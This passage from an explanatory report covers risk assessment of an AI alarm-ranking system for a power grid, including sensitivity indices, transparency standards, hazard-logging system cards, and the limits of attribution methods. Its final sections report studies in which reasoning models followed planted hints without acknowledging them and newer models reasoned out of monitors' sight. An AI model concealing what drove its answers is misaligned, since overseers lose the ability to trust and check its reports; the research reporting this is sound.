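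The company can also vary every field the system receives. A program that changes each reading, time stamp and schedule entry in turn would test the hour of the day and the clocks even if its author had not thought of them. Testers would still have to decide which of the resulting changes are wrong, and thousands of fields would produce many results to review. The draft also calls for tests of "meaningful combinations" of disturbances, and somebody has to judge which combinations are meaningful.

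### What sensor faults do to forecasts

There is good evidence that tests on clean data can hide this kind of weakness. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict future readings from past ones, using four datasets that included measurements from an electricity transformer and a wind turbine. They corrupted the past readings with eight faults, including drift, noise, a sensor stuck at one value and missing data. They left the values to be predicted unchanged, so any increase in error came from the fault.

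Some models that did well on clean data did much worse under faults, and ranking models by clean error could give a different order from ranking them by error under the worst fault. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model used without further training, had the largest relative increase in error on the transformer data. A relative increase can mislead, so Windmann and colleagues also report the clean error and the error under the worst fault.

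They also tried training models on seven other kinds of fault, none of which appeared in the test. This worked best on data from road sensors, where missing and stuck readings did most of the damage. Training on random or deliberately hostile changes worked better where distorted values were the main problem. The road-sensor result is encouraging for unforeseen risks because it suggests that training on known faults can help with faults outside the training set. But the researchers deliberately chose training faults that resembled the test faults, so the result provides little evidence about entirely new kinds of fault.

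Windmann and colleagues injected one fault at a time and excluded cascading effects. They caution that a good result is evidence of robustness only in the scenarios tested. Their test would show how a frozen reading affects a forecast, but not what happens when that reading comes from a line where a crew is working.

### Changing the assumptions behind a risk estimate

Assuming that dispatchers are tired raised the grid company's risk estimate from 800 to 2,400 customer-hours a year, with every other assumption kept at its usual value. If the system also recommends a disastrous action once in five years instead of once in ten, the estimate rises to 4,800. An analyst who changes only one assumption at a time would miss this combined effect.

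Changing one factor at a time explores only a few lines through the space of possibilities, and all of them pass through the same starting point. Variance-based analysis covers the whole space. The analyst treats each uncertain factor *X*ᵢ as a random variable with a stated range, runs the risk model many times and asks how much of the variance of the result *Y* comes from each factor. Two numbers describe the answer. The first-order index measures what a factor does by itself:

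*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

Here E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] is the average result when *X*ᵢ has a known value and everything else varies. If that average moves a lot as *X*ᵢ changes, the index is high. The total index also includes everything the factor does in combination with others:

*T*ᵢ = 1 − Var(E[*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

*X*₋ᵢ stands for all the factors except *X*ᵢ. The fraction is the share of the variance that these other factors explain alone, so *T*ᵢ is the share that involves *X*ᵢ. A factor with a total index near zero can safely stay at its usual value, as long as the stated ranges are right.

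The two indices can differ completely. Take *Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂, where the factors are independent and both average zero:

1. If we know *X*₁, the average result is *X*₁ × E[*X*₂] = *X*₁ × 0 = 0.
2. This average is zero whatever *X*₁ is, so its variance is zero and *S*₁ = 0. By symmetry, *S*₂ = 0.
3. The only factor other than *X*₁ is *X*₂, and it explains none of the variance alone. Therefore *T*₁ = 1 − 0 = 1, and likewise *T*₂ = 1.

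All the variation in the result comes from the two factors acting together, so each has a first-order index of zero even though both matter. Changing one factor at a time also misses the danger of the combination, because if both start at their average of zero, the result stays at zero however far either one moves alone.

### The frozen reading and the repair crew

The same pattern appears on the grid. Suppose a line's reading is frozen 1% of the time, a crew is at work on the line 2% of the time, the two are independent, and a dangerous recommendation follows whenever both are true (all illustrative). The indices are then:

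| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Reading is frozen | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Crew is on the line | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The factors' means are not zero here, so the first-order indices are slightly above zero. But they account for only 3% of the variance, and the other 97% comes from the interaction between the two factors. An analyst who saw only the first-order indices might drop both factors from the study. The gap between each factor's first-order and total-order indices is a sign that the factor is dangerous in combination with another, and the analyst can look for that other factor among those with a similar gap.

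This check is useful because nobody has to suspect the pair beforehand. With 60 factors, a common procedure needs 62 model runs per random sample, so 1,000 samples would require 62,000 runs. A spreadsheet can do this in seconds, while a grid simulation that takes a minute per run would need 43 days. The results indicate which factors interact with others, whether in pairs, triples or larger combinations, without the company having to test each combination.

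Random sampling can miss rare combinations. The frozen reading and the crew coincide 0.02% of the time, so 1,000 random samples have an 82% chance of containing no such case, in which case the analysis would find nothing. The analyst can make both conditions more common in the simulation, but this changes the indices, which depend on the stated ranges as well as the system. If each condition is true half the time, the combination accounts for a third of the variance instead of 97%.

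Whether the factors are independent also matters. Suppose ice storms cover 1% of all hours, and that during a storm the reading is frozen 30% of the time and a crew is on the line 50% of the time. If storms are the only link between the two, a frozen reading and a crew on the line coincide in at least 0.15% of all hours, more than seven times as often as if they were independent. Ordinary variance-based indices assume independent factors, so the company should include ice storms as a separate factor.

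### Residual risk in an automated car

BMW's first Level 3 driving system went through an assessment of this kind. The system drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method through worked examples with simplified numbers.

In one example, engineers want to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a car intruding into the lane. They consider the intruder's offset and angle, their own car's speed, and rain. They first change one factor at a time, in 100 experiments, and find that offset and speed matter. They then try all 16 combinations of high and low values, in 96 experiments, and find that the angle also matters and that it interacts with speed.

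The simpler, one-at-a-time design failed because it tested the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect. The data came from a known formula that contains the terms −2*x*₂ − 2*x*₂*x*₃, where *x*₂ is the angle and *x*₃ the speed, with low and high values coded as −1 and +1. At low speed, *x*₃ = −1 and the two terms cancel. At high speed, they add up to −4*x*₂, a large effect. The better design used slightly fewer experiments and gave confidence intervals about a third narrower.

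Werling and colleagues later applied sensitivity analysis to residual risk. They simulated 100,000 encounters with a partly blocked lane and estimated about 1.1 injuries of the relevant severity per million hours, roughly ten times the budget for all scenarios together. Plots of injury risk against each factor showed that the car's initial speed was the dominant factor, because higher speed went with later detection and longer braking. More precise control of the car would have reduced the risk very little.

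Lowering the system's top speed would have made it much less useful, and shortening the sensors' reaction delay would have caused more false braking. Fleet data showed that cars typically intruded because the next lane was congested, so the engineers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They chose the limit using a local analysis, which measures how the risk responds to small changes around one setting. Werling and colleagues also warn that a 10% reduction in the most dangerous scenario can be worth more than a 90% reduction in a harmless one. The example shows how sensitivity analysis can direct safety work to where it matters, but not how much risk the method removed from the real car.

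### Factors that nobody included

The main limit of every method above is that analysts can vary only the factors someone has put into the model. If a risk model omits clock drift, the analysis produces no sensitivity index for it. The analysis still divides all the variance among the included factors, so the percentages may look complete.

Another example from Werling and colleagues can be used to show how large the resulting error may be. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the system is estimated to fail about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Doubling all three failure rates makes system failures about four times as frequent. Now suppose, for illustration, that one encounter in 10,000 has a feature that blinds two sensors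 at once. The system then fails about ten times as often as originally estimated, and no change to the three separate failure rates would have revealed the shared cause.

BMW's method deals with this by modelling common causes explicitly. For example, stationary objects can be hard for both radar and lidar to detect. But engineers have to identify each common cause first, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked whole hazard scenarios. They rely on monitoring cars in use to catch what the analysis missed.

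A company can sometimes tell that a factor is missing without knowing what it is. Suppose the grid company's model explains 60% of the variation in how often the system misranks alarms at different substations, and chance would account for another 10%. Something else must be causing the remaining 30%, so the company has good reason to send an engineer to the worst substations. This method only works for failures common enough to show a pattern.

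### Sensitivity as a grade

Governments grade information by the damage its disclosure could do. In the United States, the usual levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Safety engineers grade functions by the harm a failure could cause, as the car industry does with its classes A to D. A component's grade then determines how much scrutiny it gets. In Werling and colleagues' example, the software that counts the three sensors' votes is in class B. Engineers have to run automated analysis on its code and test every line and branch, but the standard requires them to calculate the rate of random hardware failures only for higher classes.

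Grading risk makes sense because no organisation can examine everything with equal care. Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 likewise ties the frequency of robustness tests during operation to risk, with more frequent tests for high-risk applications. A high grade can therefore help uncover unforeseen failures simply by leading to more tests.

A low grade can keep a failure hidden, because assessors base it on the harms they already know about. If the grid company classes crew notes as routine paperwork, nobody will test them or learn that a misleading note can produce a dangerous recommendation. The absence of bad findings then appears to justify the low grade. The company should grade each input by the worst action it could influence, and reconsider the grade whenever a new hazard involves that input.

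Grading items separately can also miss a danger that comes from combining them, just as first-order indices miss interactions between inputs. An attacker would learn little from the position of one breaker or a single entry in the maintenance schedule, but could work out from a complete set of both which lines are critical to the grid on a given day. The company may therefore have to grade the collection higher than any item in it, which leaves fewer people able to look at the data and notice that something is wrong.

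## Assessing how transparent a system is

Every restriction on who may see information about a system also reduces the number of people who could notice something wrong with it. For the grid company's alarm system, a transparency assessment might produce this record:

| Subject | Who may see it | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Vendor and grid company | Compare a sample with the company's own archive |
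| Design | Vendor, with a summary for the company | Run a test copy and see whether it behaves as described |
| Known limits | Grid company and dispatchers | Try to reproduce one of them |
| Test results | Grid company and regulator | Repeat the tests on storms the vendor has not seen |
| Changes | Grid company | Compare the installed version with the change log |
| Incident history | Vendor only | Ask the vendor's other customers |

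Vendors' documents neglect the last column most often. Many developers publish a model card, which briefly describes a model's purpose, training data and limits, or a system card, which also covers the software around the model. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Powell and Oswald (2024) found that these documents often fail to separate claims from evidence. An official told them that people can simply write an opinion on a model card. For example, "The system ranks the right alarm first in 96% of storms" is a claim, and the recorded storms with the system's rankings are the evidence.

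### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

An assessor also needs a way to decide how much transparency is enough. IEEE (2022), an engineers' association, publishes a standard for this, IEEE 7001-2021. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft they helped to write. The draft covers both robots and software that makes recommendations. They define transparency as giving someone honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour in a form meaningful to that person. A vendor therefore does not make a system transparent to a dispatcher by handing over the source code.

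The standard distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. To award a level, an assessor only has to establish whether the required feature is present. Winfield and colleagues give shortened definitions for robots, two sets of which are paraphrased here:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
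|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and actions |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
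| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

Suppose the grid vendor supplies a manual, and dispatchers can enter an imaginary fault to see what the system would recommend. The system then has levels 1 and 4 for users. It can have level 4 without levels 2 and 3 because the users' levels do not build on one another.

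Under the investigators' levels, the control room's recordings of its screens and telephone calls are enough for level 1. The system also logs every reading, command and recommendation with the time, but it stops at level 2 because the log is in the vendor's own format. The log already contains the recommendations that level 3 requires.

These grades show that a feature exists but not how well it works. If the times in the log come from substation clocks that drift, investigators may put events in the wrong order, yet the system would still be graded level 2. A claim of compliance alone means even less, since a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, which a vendor could achieve with a user manual. Winfield and colleagues call such a claim misleading and want vendors to state the level for every group.

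### Specifying transparency before buying

The standard describes two procedures. In a system transparency specification, a developer or buyer decides before or during a system's design which transparency levels it needs. In a system transparency assessment, someone determines which levels an existing system has.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with a fictional vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. Its maker chooses level 3 for accident investigators and records that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording the reason is useful because a reviewer can see that it no longer applies if the maker later adds a learning component.

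The grid company might require level 4 for investigators, because its system learned from data and a bad recommendation could kill someone. The assessment found level 2, so the company can ask the vendor for what is missing to reach level 4. As with robustness thresholds, it should set the required levels before signing the contract.

Some of the higher levels may be hard to reach. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that several depended on techniques still being researched, especially for systems that learn. Even if a log contains a reason for every recommendation, those reasons may be wrong, which is a general problem with explanations of single outputs.

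### What ISO/IEC 12792 adds

IEEE 7001 grades what each group receives, but a buyer also needs a list of what there is to ask for. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) provides one. The standard, numbered 12792, sorts information into four levels:

- *Context*: effects on society and the environment, including labour practices.
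- *System*: intended and precluded uses, functional limitations, logging, and how the system compares with alternatives.
- *Model*: how the developer built it, and which other models it depends on.
- *Dataset*: where the data came from, their biases and limitations, and how the developer prepared and maintains them.

The grid company could go through the list with the vendor and note every item left blank. ISO/IEC intends the information to help customers judge whether a system suits their situation and auditors check whether it meets requirements. However, the taxonomy cannot show whether an entry is true, and it does not define grades of transparency.

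Unlike ISO/IEC's 2024 draft, the published standard has a separate clause on disclosure constraints. This is a sensible addition, because a blank can mean that the vendor is keeping something secret or that it does not know. The grid company should insist on knowing which. A secret may be harmless, but if the vendor does not know how its data were labelled, nobody has been able to look for the failures that the labels might cause.

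### System cards with a running hazard log

A document written at release soon goes out of date, so *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "hazard-aware system card" that the developer updates with each version. The card describes the system's design and intended use, lists known hazards and the safeguards against them, and records what the developer has fixed. Each hazard gets an AI Safety Hazard (ASH) number, such as ASH-2025-0023. The numbering is modelled on CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws in software.

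In a fictional example, users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer assigns the hazard a number, makes a filter more sensitive and changes the chatbot's standing instructions. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the hazard, the fix and the affected parts. Software can also read the card, so a customer could automatically block any update whose card lists a hazard without the developer's response to it.

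A log like this would help most with risks that somebody already knows about, such as the neglected alarms from old transformers. Once the vendor gave that hazard a number in the log, every customer would learn of it.

Under the proposal, developers would assign their own numbers because there is no central body to do it, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that this could lead to duplicates and confusion. Their earlier work also lets a developer use the statement of scope to exclude known problems that it cannot or will not fix, so a customer should read that statement as carefully as the log.

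Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate most of the card, because engineers may otherwise neglect it. But an official interviewed by Powell and Oswald warned that automatic completion relieves people of the responsibility to consider what else they should communicate. It seems best to automate version numbers and test results, and to have a named engineer write the known limits. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have published sample code, but they do not report testing whether such cards prevent accidents.

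### How disclosure exposes unforeseen risks

The vendor and the grid company may each have only part of the information needed to recognise a hazard. Suppose the vendor discloses that the system learned which alarms are important from which ones dispatchers logged. The vendor sees this as a technical detail, but the company's shift manager knows that only two people work at night and that they log alarms only when they have time. With both facts, the manager can predict before anyone runs a test that the system will underrate night-time alarms.

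This works only if the disclosure is specific enough. The manager would have learned nothing from "trained on ten years of operational data." The disclosure also has to reach someone who knows local conditions, and a document filed by the purchasing department may never reach that person.

Independent assessors can also help because they do not share all the vendor's assumptions. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a market in such assessments. According to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, the field needs a more diverse workforce to challenge assumptions about AI systems and identify the full range of risks.

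Some evidence suggests that different assessors notice different things. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had both human researchers and an AI agent search six companies' public material for answers to 100 questions. The agent found relevant information the humans had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and missed information they had found on eight. People still had to check the agent's findings, because some only looked relevant. Neither search was complete, even though looking for published facts is easier than looking for hazards.

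An outside assessor who receives only the vendor's documents will probably miss what the vendor missed. If every simulated repair ends on schedule, for example, the test report will not show any problems that late repairs cause. The assessor needs to be able to run new tests and talk to the dispatchers.

### How much leading developers disclose

Wan and colleagues' index is meant mainly to measure how open the developers of foundation models are. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Each of the index's 100 questions is worth one point. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

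The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The index assessed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

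The average was 58 in 2024, but the figures are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the earlier questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and revised the rest, often making them stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also notes the change in criteria. Some evidence still points to a real decline in places. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that prepared their own reports for the index fell from 14 to seven.

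For a security-critical buyer, the total score is less useful than the answers to particular questions. A company gets one point for disclosing how much water it used in training, and one for disclosing how much its training data overlap with the test questions. The overlap, which no company disclosed adequately, matters much more to the grid company, because a model trained on the test questions will do better on the test than in use.

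The index also counts only public information, but a vendor may tell a customer more under contract. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, although one company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for such firms.

### The case for restriction and the case for openness

Some information is dangerous to publish. If the vendor publishes a hazard log that quotes a crew note that makes the system recommend closing the wrong breaker, attackers no longer have to search for such a note. Winfield and colleagues observe that a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence in security. Slow repairs increase this danger on a power grid. If attackers can use a published flaw within two days and the company needs 60 days to test and install a repair (illustrative figures), publication leaves the grid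 exposed for 58 days.

Suppliers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Officials told Powell and Oswald that suppliers are not fully open about their training data because they worry about copyright and intellectual property.

However, an attacker may find the flaw without help while other utilities remain unaware of it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare system cards with open-source software, whose code anyone may read. Critics expected this openness to help attackers, but the researchers argue that public scrutiny uncovered more flaws, shortened repair times and made the software more secure overall. Vendors may also call a flaw sensitive when disclosing it would only embarrass them.

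The comparison with open source is weaker for a control room. Thousands of programmers can examine a popular open-source program, but few outsiders can test a system that depends on one company's grid, and the company cannot install fixes overnight. Publishing everything therefore seems hard to justify in this setting, though there is a strong argument for telling other operators.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest publishing the design, the evaluation methods and the hazards in general terms, while sharing exact attacks and filter settings only with trusted people. The developer would keep public and internal versions of the card. The vendor's public card could state that misleading text in crew notes can affect recommendations, and the internal card could give the exact wording. The public version gives attackers a hint, but other operators need the same information to protect themselves.

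### When the use itself is secret

In classified work, the customer also withholds information from the developer. An intelligence agency that gets a bad answer may be unable to send the developer the question, because the question would reveal what the agency is investigating. The developer then cannot reproduce the failure, repair it or warn other customers. Its failure statistics also leave out some of the settings where failures matter most. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations through a new model would not work, since the developer would have no conversations to replay.

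Powell and Oswald designed a system card for this situation, based on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. The supplier and the agency fill in the card together where they can. The agency completes the part on the system's mission and legal basis alone to keep the purpose of the work secret. The supplier contributes most to the part on the supply chain, including the origin of the data, models and hardware. For sensitive uses, at least one contributor should ideally have a security clearance so the two sides can talk openly.

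The card also requires evidence for the supplier's claims, such as reports from government visits to the supplier. The agency can write disclosure duties into the contract. If the supplier still will not or cannot answer, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the residual risk. Powell and Oswald expect the agency to run its own performance tests in most cases, because the supplier cannot fully reproduce the conditions of use. The people who review the card should not be those who completed it.

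GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has already built a system called Bailo that stores model cards centrally and requires a technical review and a policy review of each one. Bailo shows that an intelligence agency can make documentation part of its approval process, although Powell and Oswald do not report how many problems the reviews have caught.

In 2024, the full framework was a proposal illustrated with hypothetical cases. A UK government page, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, lists two limitations of the framework: it takes a lot of expertise, and suppliers may be reluctant to share all relevant information. Some of Powell and Oswald's interviewees also feared that reviews would become a rubber stamp. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that various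 factors still limit the supply of and demand for assurance services.

### Tiered access on the grid

The grid company could use a similar arrangement without classifying the whole system. Dispatchers would see the system's known limits, and the company's engineers would also see the test results and the change log. Two outside assessors with security clearance would have access to the real grid model, the incident history and the exact wording of known attacks. Other utilities would receive a general description of the hazards.

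Cleared assessors are a good compromise, but they may share the assumptions that outsiders are mainly brought in to challenge. Few people hold clearance, and many of them have worked for the same agencies and contractors. Cleared assessors also cannot freely discuss a strange result with a colleague who might recognise it.

One remedy is for the assessors to rewrite each finding without its secret details. For example, they can report that a clock that is three minutes wrong can reverse the order of two alarms, without saying which substation has the faulty clock. If the vendor can reproduce the failure on an invented grid, uncleared experts can study it there. Some failures depend on the real layout of the grid and can't be reproduced this way, so only the company's cleared assessors can study them.

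## How explaining single outputs differs from assessing risk

A local explanation describes why a model gave one particular output. A vendor can offer one with each recommendation even if it keeps the system's design and training data secret. The explanation can help a dispatcher decide whether to trust that recommendation, but a buyer can easily mistake it for evidence that the whole system is safe.

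### Dividing a score among its inputs

Many local explanations are feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the responsibility for an output. One widely used method adapts the economist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 approach to dividing a team's winnings fairly among players who contribute different amounts. It treats the inputs as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

Suppose a transformer overheats at 02:10. The grid system gives the alarm 60 points out of 100, which puts it twelfth on the screen. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the score depends only on the temperature and the hour. The analyst holds some inputs at their actual values, fills in the others from past alarms, and averages the resulting scores (all illustrative):

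| Inputs held at their actual values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Temperature | 80 |
| Hour | 40 |
| Both | 60 |

The temperature's contribution depends on the order in which the analyst adds the inputs. If the temperature comes first, it raises the score from 50 to 80, or 30 points. If it comes after the hour, it raises the score from 40 to 60, or 20 points. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 25. The hour lowers the score by 10 points if it comes first and by 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −15. The two values add up to 10, the difference between this alarm's score of 60 and the average score of 50.

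For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

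The −15 for the hour makes the night-shift bias visible, but it depends on which alarms the analyst uses for comparison. If the missing values come only from other night alarms, the average score is 40 before the temperature is added and 60 after, with or without the actual hour, so the hour's value is zero. Both calculations are correct, but the second compares one night alarm with others affected by the same bias.

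*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes another kind of local explanation, the counterfactual, which is an input changed just enough to flip the model's decision. Here it might be the same alarm at 14:10, which the system would have ranked third. A dispatcher would probably find this easier to use than a list of Shapley values.

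### Saliency maps and stated reasons

For images, engineers usually draw attributions as a heat map, or saliency map. The simplest version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel, taken one at a time, became slightly brighter. This is the size of the gradient, |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|, where *f* is the score and *x*ᵢ is the pixel.

A gradient can mislead because it describes only the effect of very small changes. In the stability example, the alarm score is max(0, 4*x* − *y*). When both readings equal 1, the saliency is 4 for *x* and 1 for *y*. If *x* drops to 0.2, the score and both gradients are zero. Saliency then assigns *x* no importance, even though its low reading is why the score is zero. Integrated Gradients, a later method, reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

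A language model can also explain its outputs in words. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the grid vendor adds a language model that puts a reason under each recommendation, such as "Close breaker 14 because the repair on line 14 has ended." Any dispatcher can understand this reason, but it is also a model output and may leave out whatever determined the recommendation.

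### One alarm, two tasks

An engineer who explains the transformer alarm and one who assesses the risk of the alarm system are doing different work:

| | Local explanation | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Why did this alarm rank twelfth at 02:10? | What harm could the deployed system cause, how likely is it and how severe? |
| Unit studied | One output of one model | The model together with dispatchers, crews, sensors, schedules and updates |
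| Evidence | Effects of changing the inputs, the model's internal activity, or its stated reasons | Hazard analysis, tests, failure logs and incidents |
| User | Dispatcher, accident investigator or affected customer | The manager who approves the system, or a regulator |

An explanation of an output can be completely accurate without revealing the danger. In the case of the overrunning repair, the explanation correctly cites the outdated schedule, but a crew may still die. The fault is in how information reaches the schedule, which no analysis of the model would reveal.

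People also tend to ask for explanations only of outputs they have noticed. A dispatcher may ask why a trivial alarm was ranked first, but is less likely to ask why an urgent one that nobody read was ranked twelfth. Choosing outputs at random avoids this bias but requires many explanations. If a fault affects one output in 1,000, a review of 300 randomly chosen outputs has only a 26% chance of including a case, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

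Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers this kind of analysis under "relevance", which concerns whether an output is acceptable given how the inputs influenced it. According to the draft, the analysis is valid for one input at a time. Generalising across the domain of use can be difficult when there are many dimensions, because the interpretation can vary widely between inputs. A person also has to interpret each result, and generalising amplifies that person's bias. For example, an engineer who already distrusts old transformers may take ten explanations that mention a transformer's age as confirmation and overlook that all ten alarms came at night.

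### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can test whether explanations expose an unknown fault by planting one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they tagged hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

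They then tried three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps showed which pixels mattered, TCAV measured how much the answer depended on concepts a person had defined, and the third ranked the training images by their influence on the answer.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the attribution maps usually highlighted it. The maps were much worse at revealing the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Someone unaware of the planted sign might well inspect images without it, and on those images none of the methods reliably revealed the model's reliance on it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it.

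Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who were not warned about spurious signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people less confident in the model but did not lead them to reject it. Users of the training-image ranking also gave the sound model a 3, so their doubts may have had little to do with the fault. Among participants who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

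This is good evidence that a few heat maps should not reassure anyone, but it comes from image models and methods several years old. Adebayo and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for time series, which make up most of the grid company's data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more favourable, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposed a way to compare all types of explanation method on this task.

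Newer work suggests that the false alarms are more serious. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermark.

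The models trained on the first version had learned to use the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer gave a clue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet five popular attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the models, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how important that area appeared, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, produced similar maps.

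An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have been right about one group of models and wrong about the other two. Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes of attribution methods, since the methods may have highlighted features simply because they were visible.

One response is to trace a prediction back to its training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links each prediction to specific regions of training images, and reports that this exposed shortcuts that conventional attribution missed. A similar method might trace the transformer's low rank to nights in the archive when nobody logged such alarms. That would help the grid company more than highlighting a temperature reading, because the bias came from the archive.

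### Does stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Stated reasoning is easier to test than a heat map, because researchers can give a model a hint and check whether it mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered without a hint, then with one of six hints towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

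The five text hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. Models acknowledged a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 35.5% of the time. This lower rate should concern the grid company if its system can see its own earlier recommendations, because the system might repeat one and give a different reason.

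A dispatcher who sees only the final answer would learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

The percentages depend on how the answers are judged. The 69.7% comes from one language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which used keywords and a panel of three other models, gave 82.6% for the same answers. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, since Young ran each question only once with each hint. The hints were explicit, so models may mention subtler influences less often. Young also knew which influence to look for, whereas the grid company would have to notice that an explanation left out a reason the company had never thought of.

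Written reasoning is more trustworthy in some situations than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence for and against trusting it. Some studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. Another found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so the later reasoning plays no part in reaching it. A model's stated reason for a hard switching plan may therefore deserve more trust than its reason for an easy one.

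This advantage may shrink as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's reasoning to be less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In its pre-release tests, Britain's AI Security Institute similarly found that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute notes that developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. Such a monitor has less to read if important steps no longer appear in the text.

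### Comparing thousands of explanations

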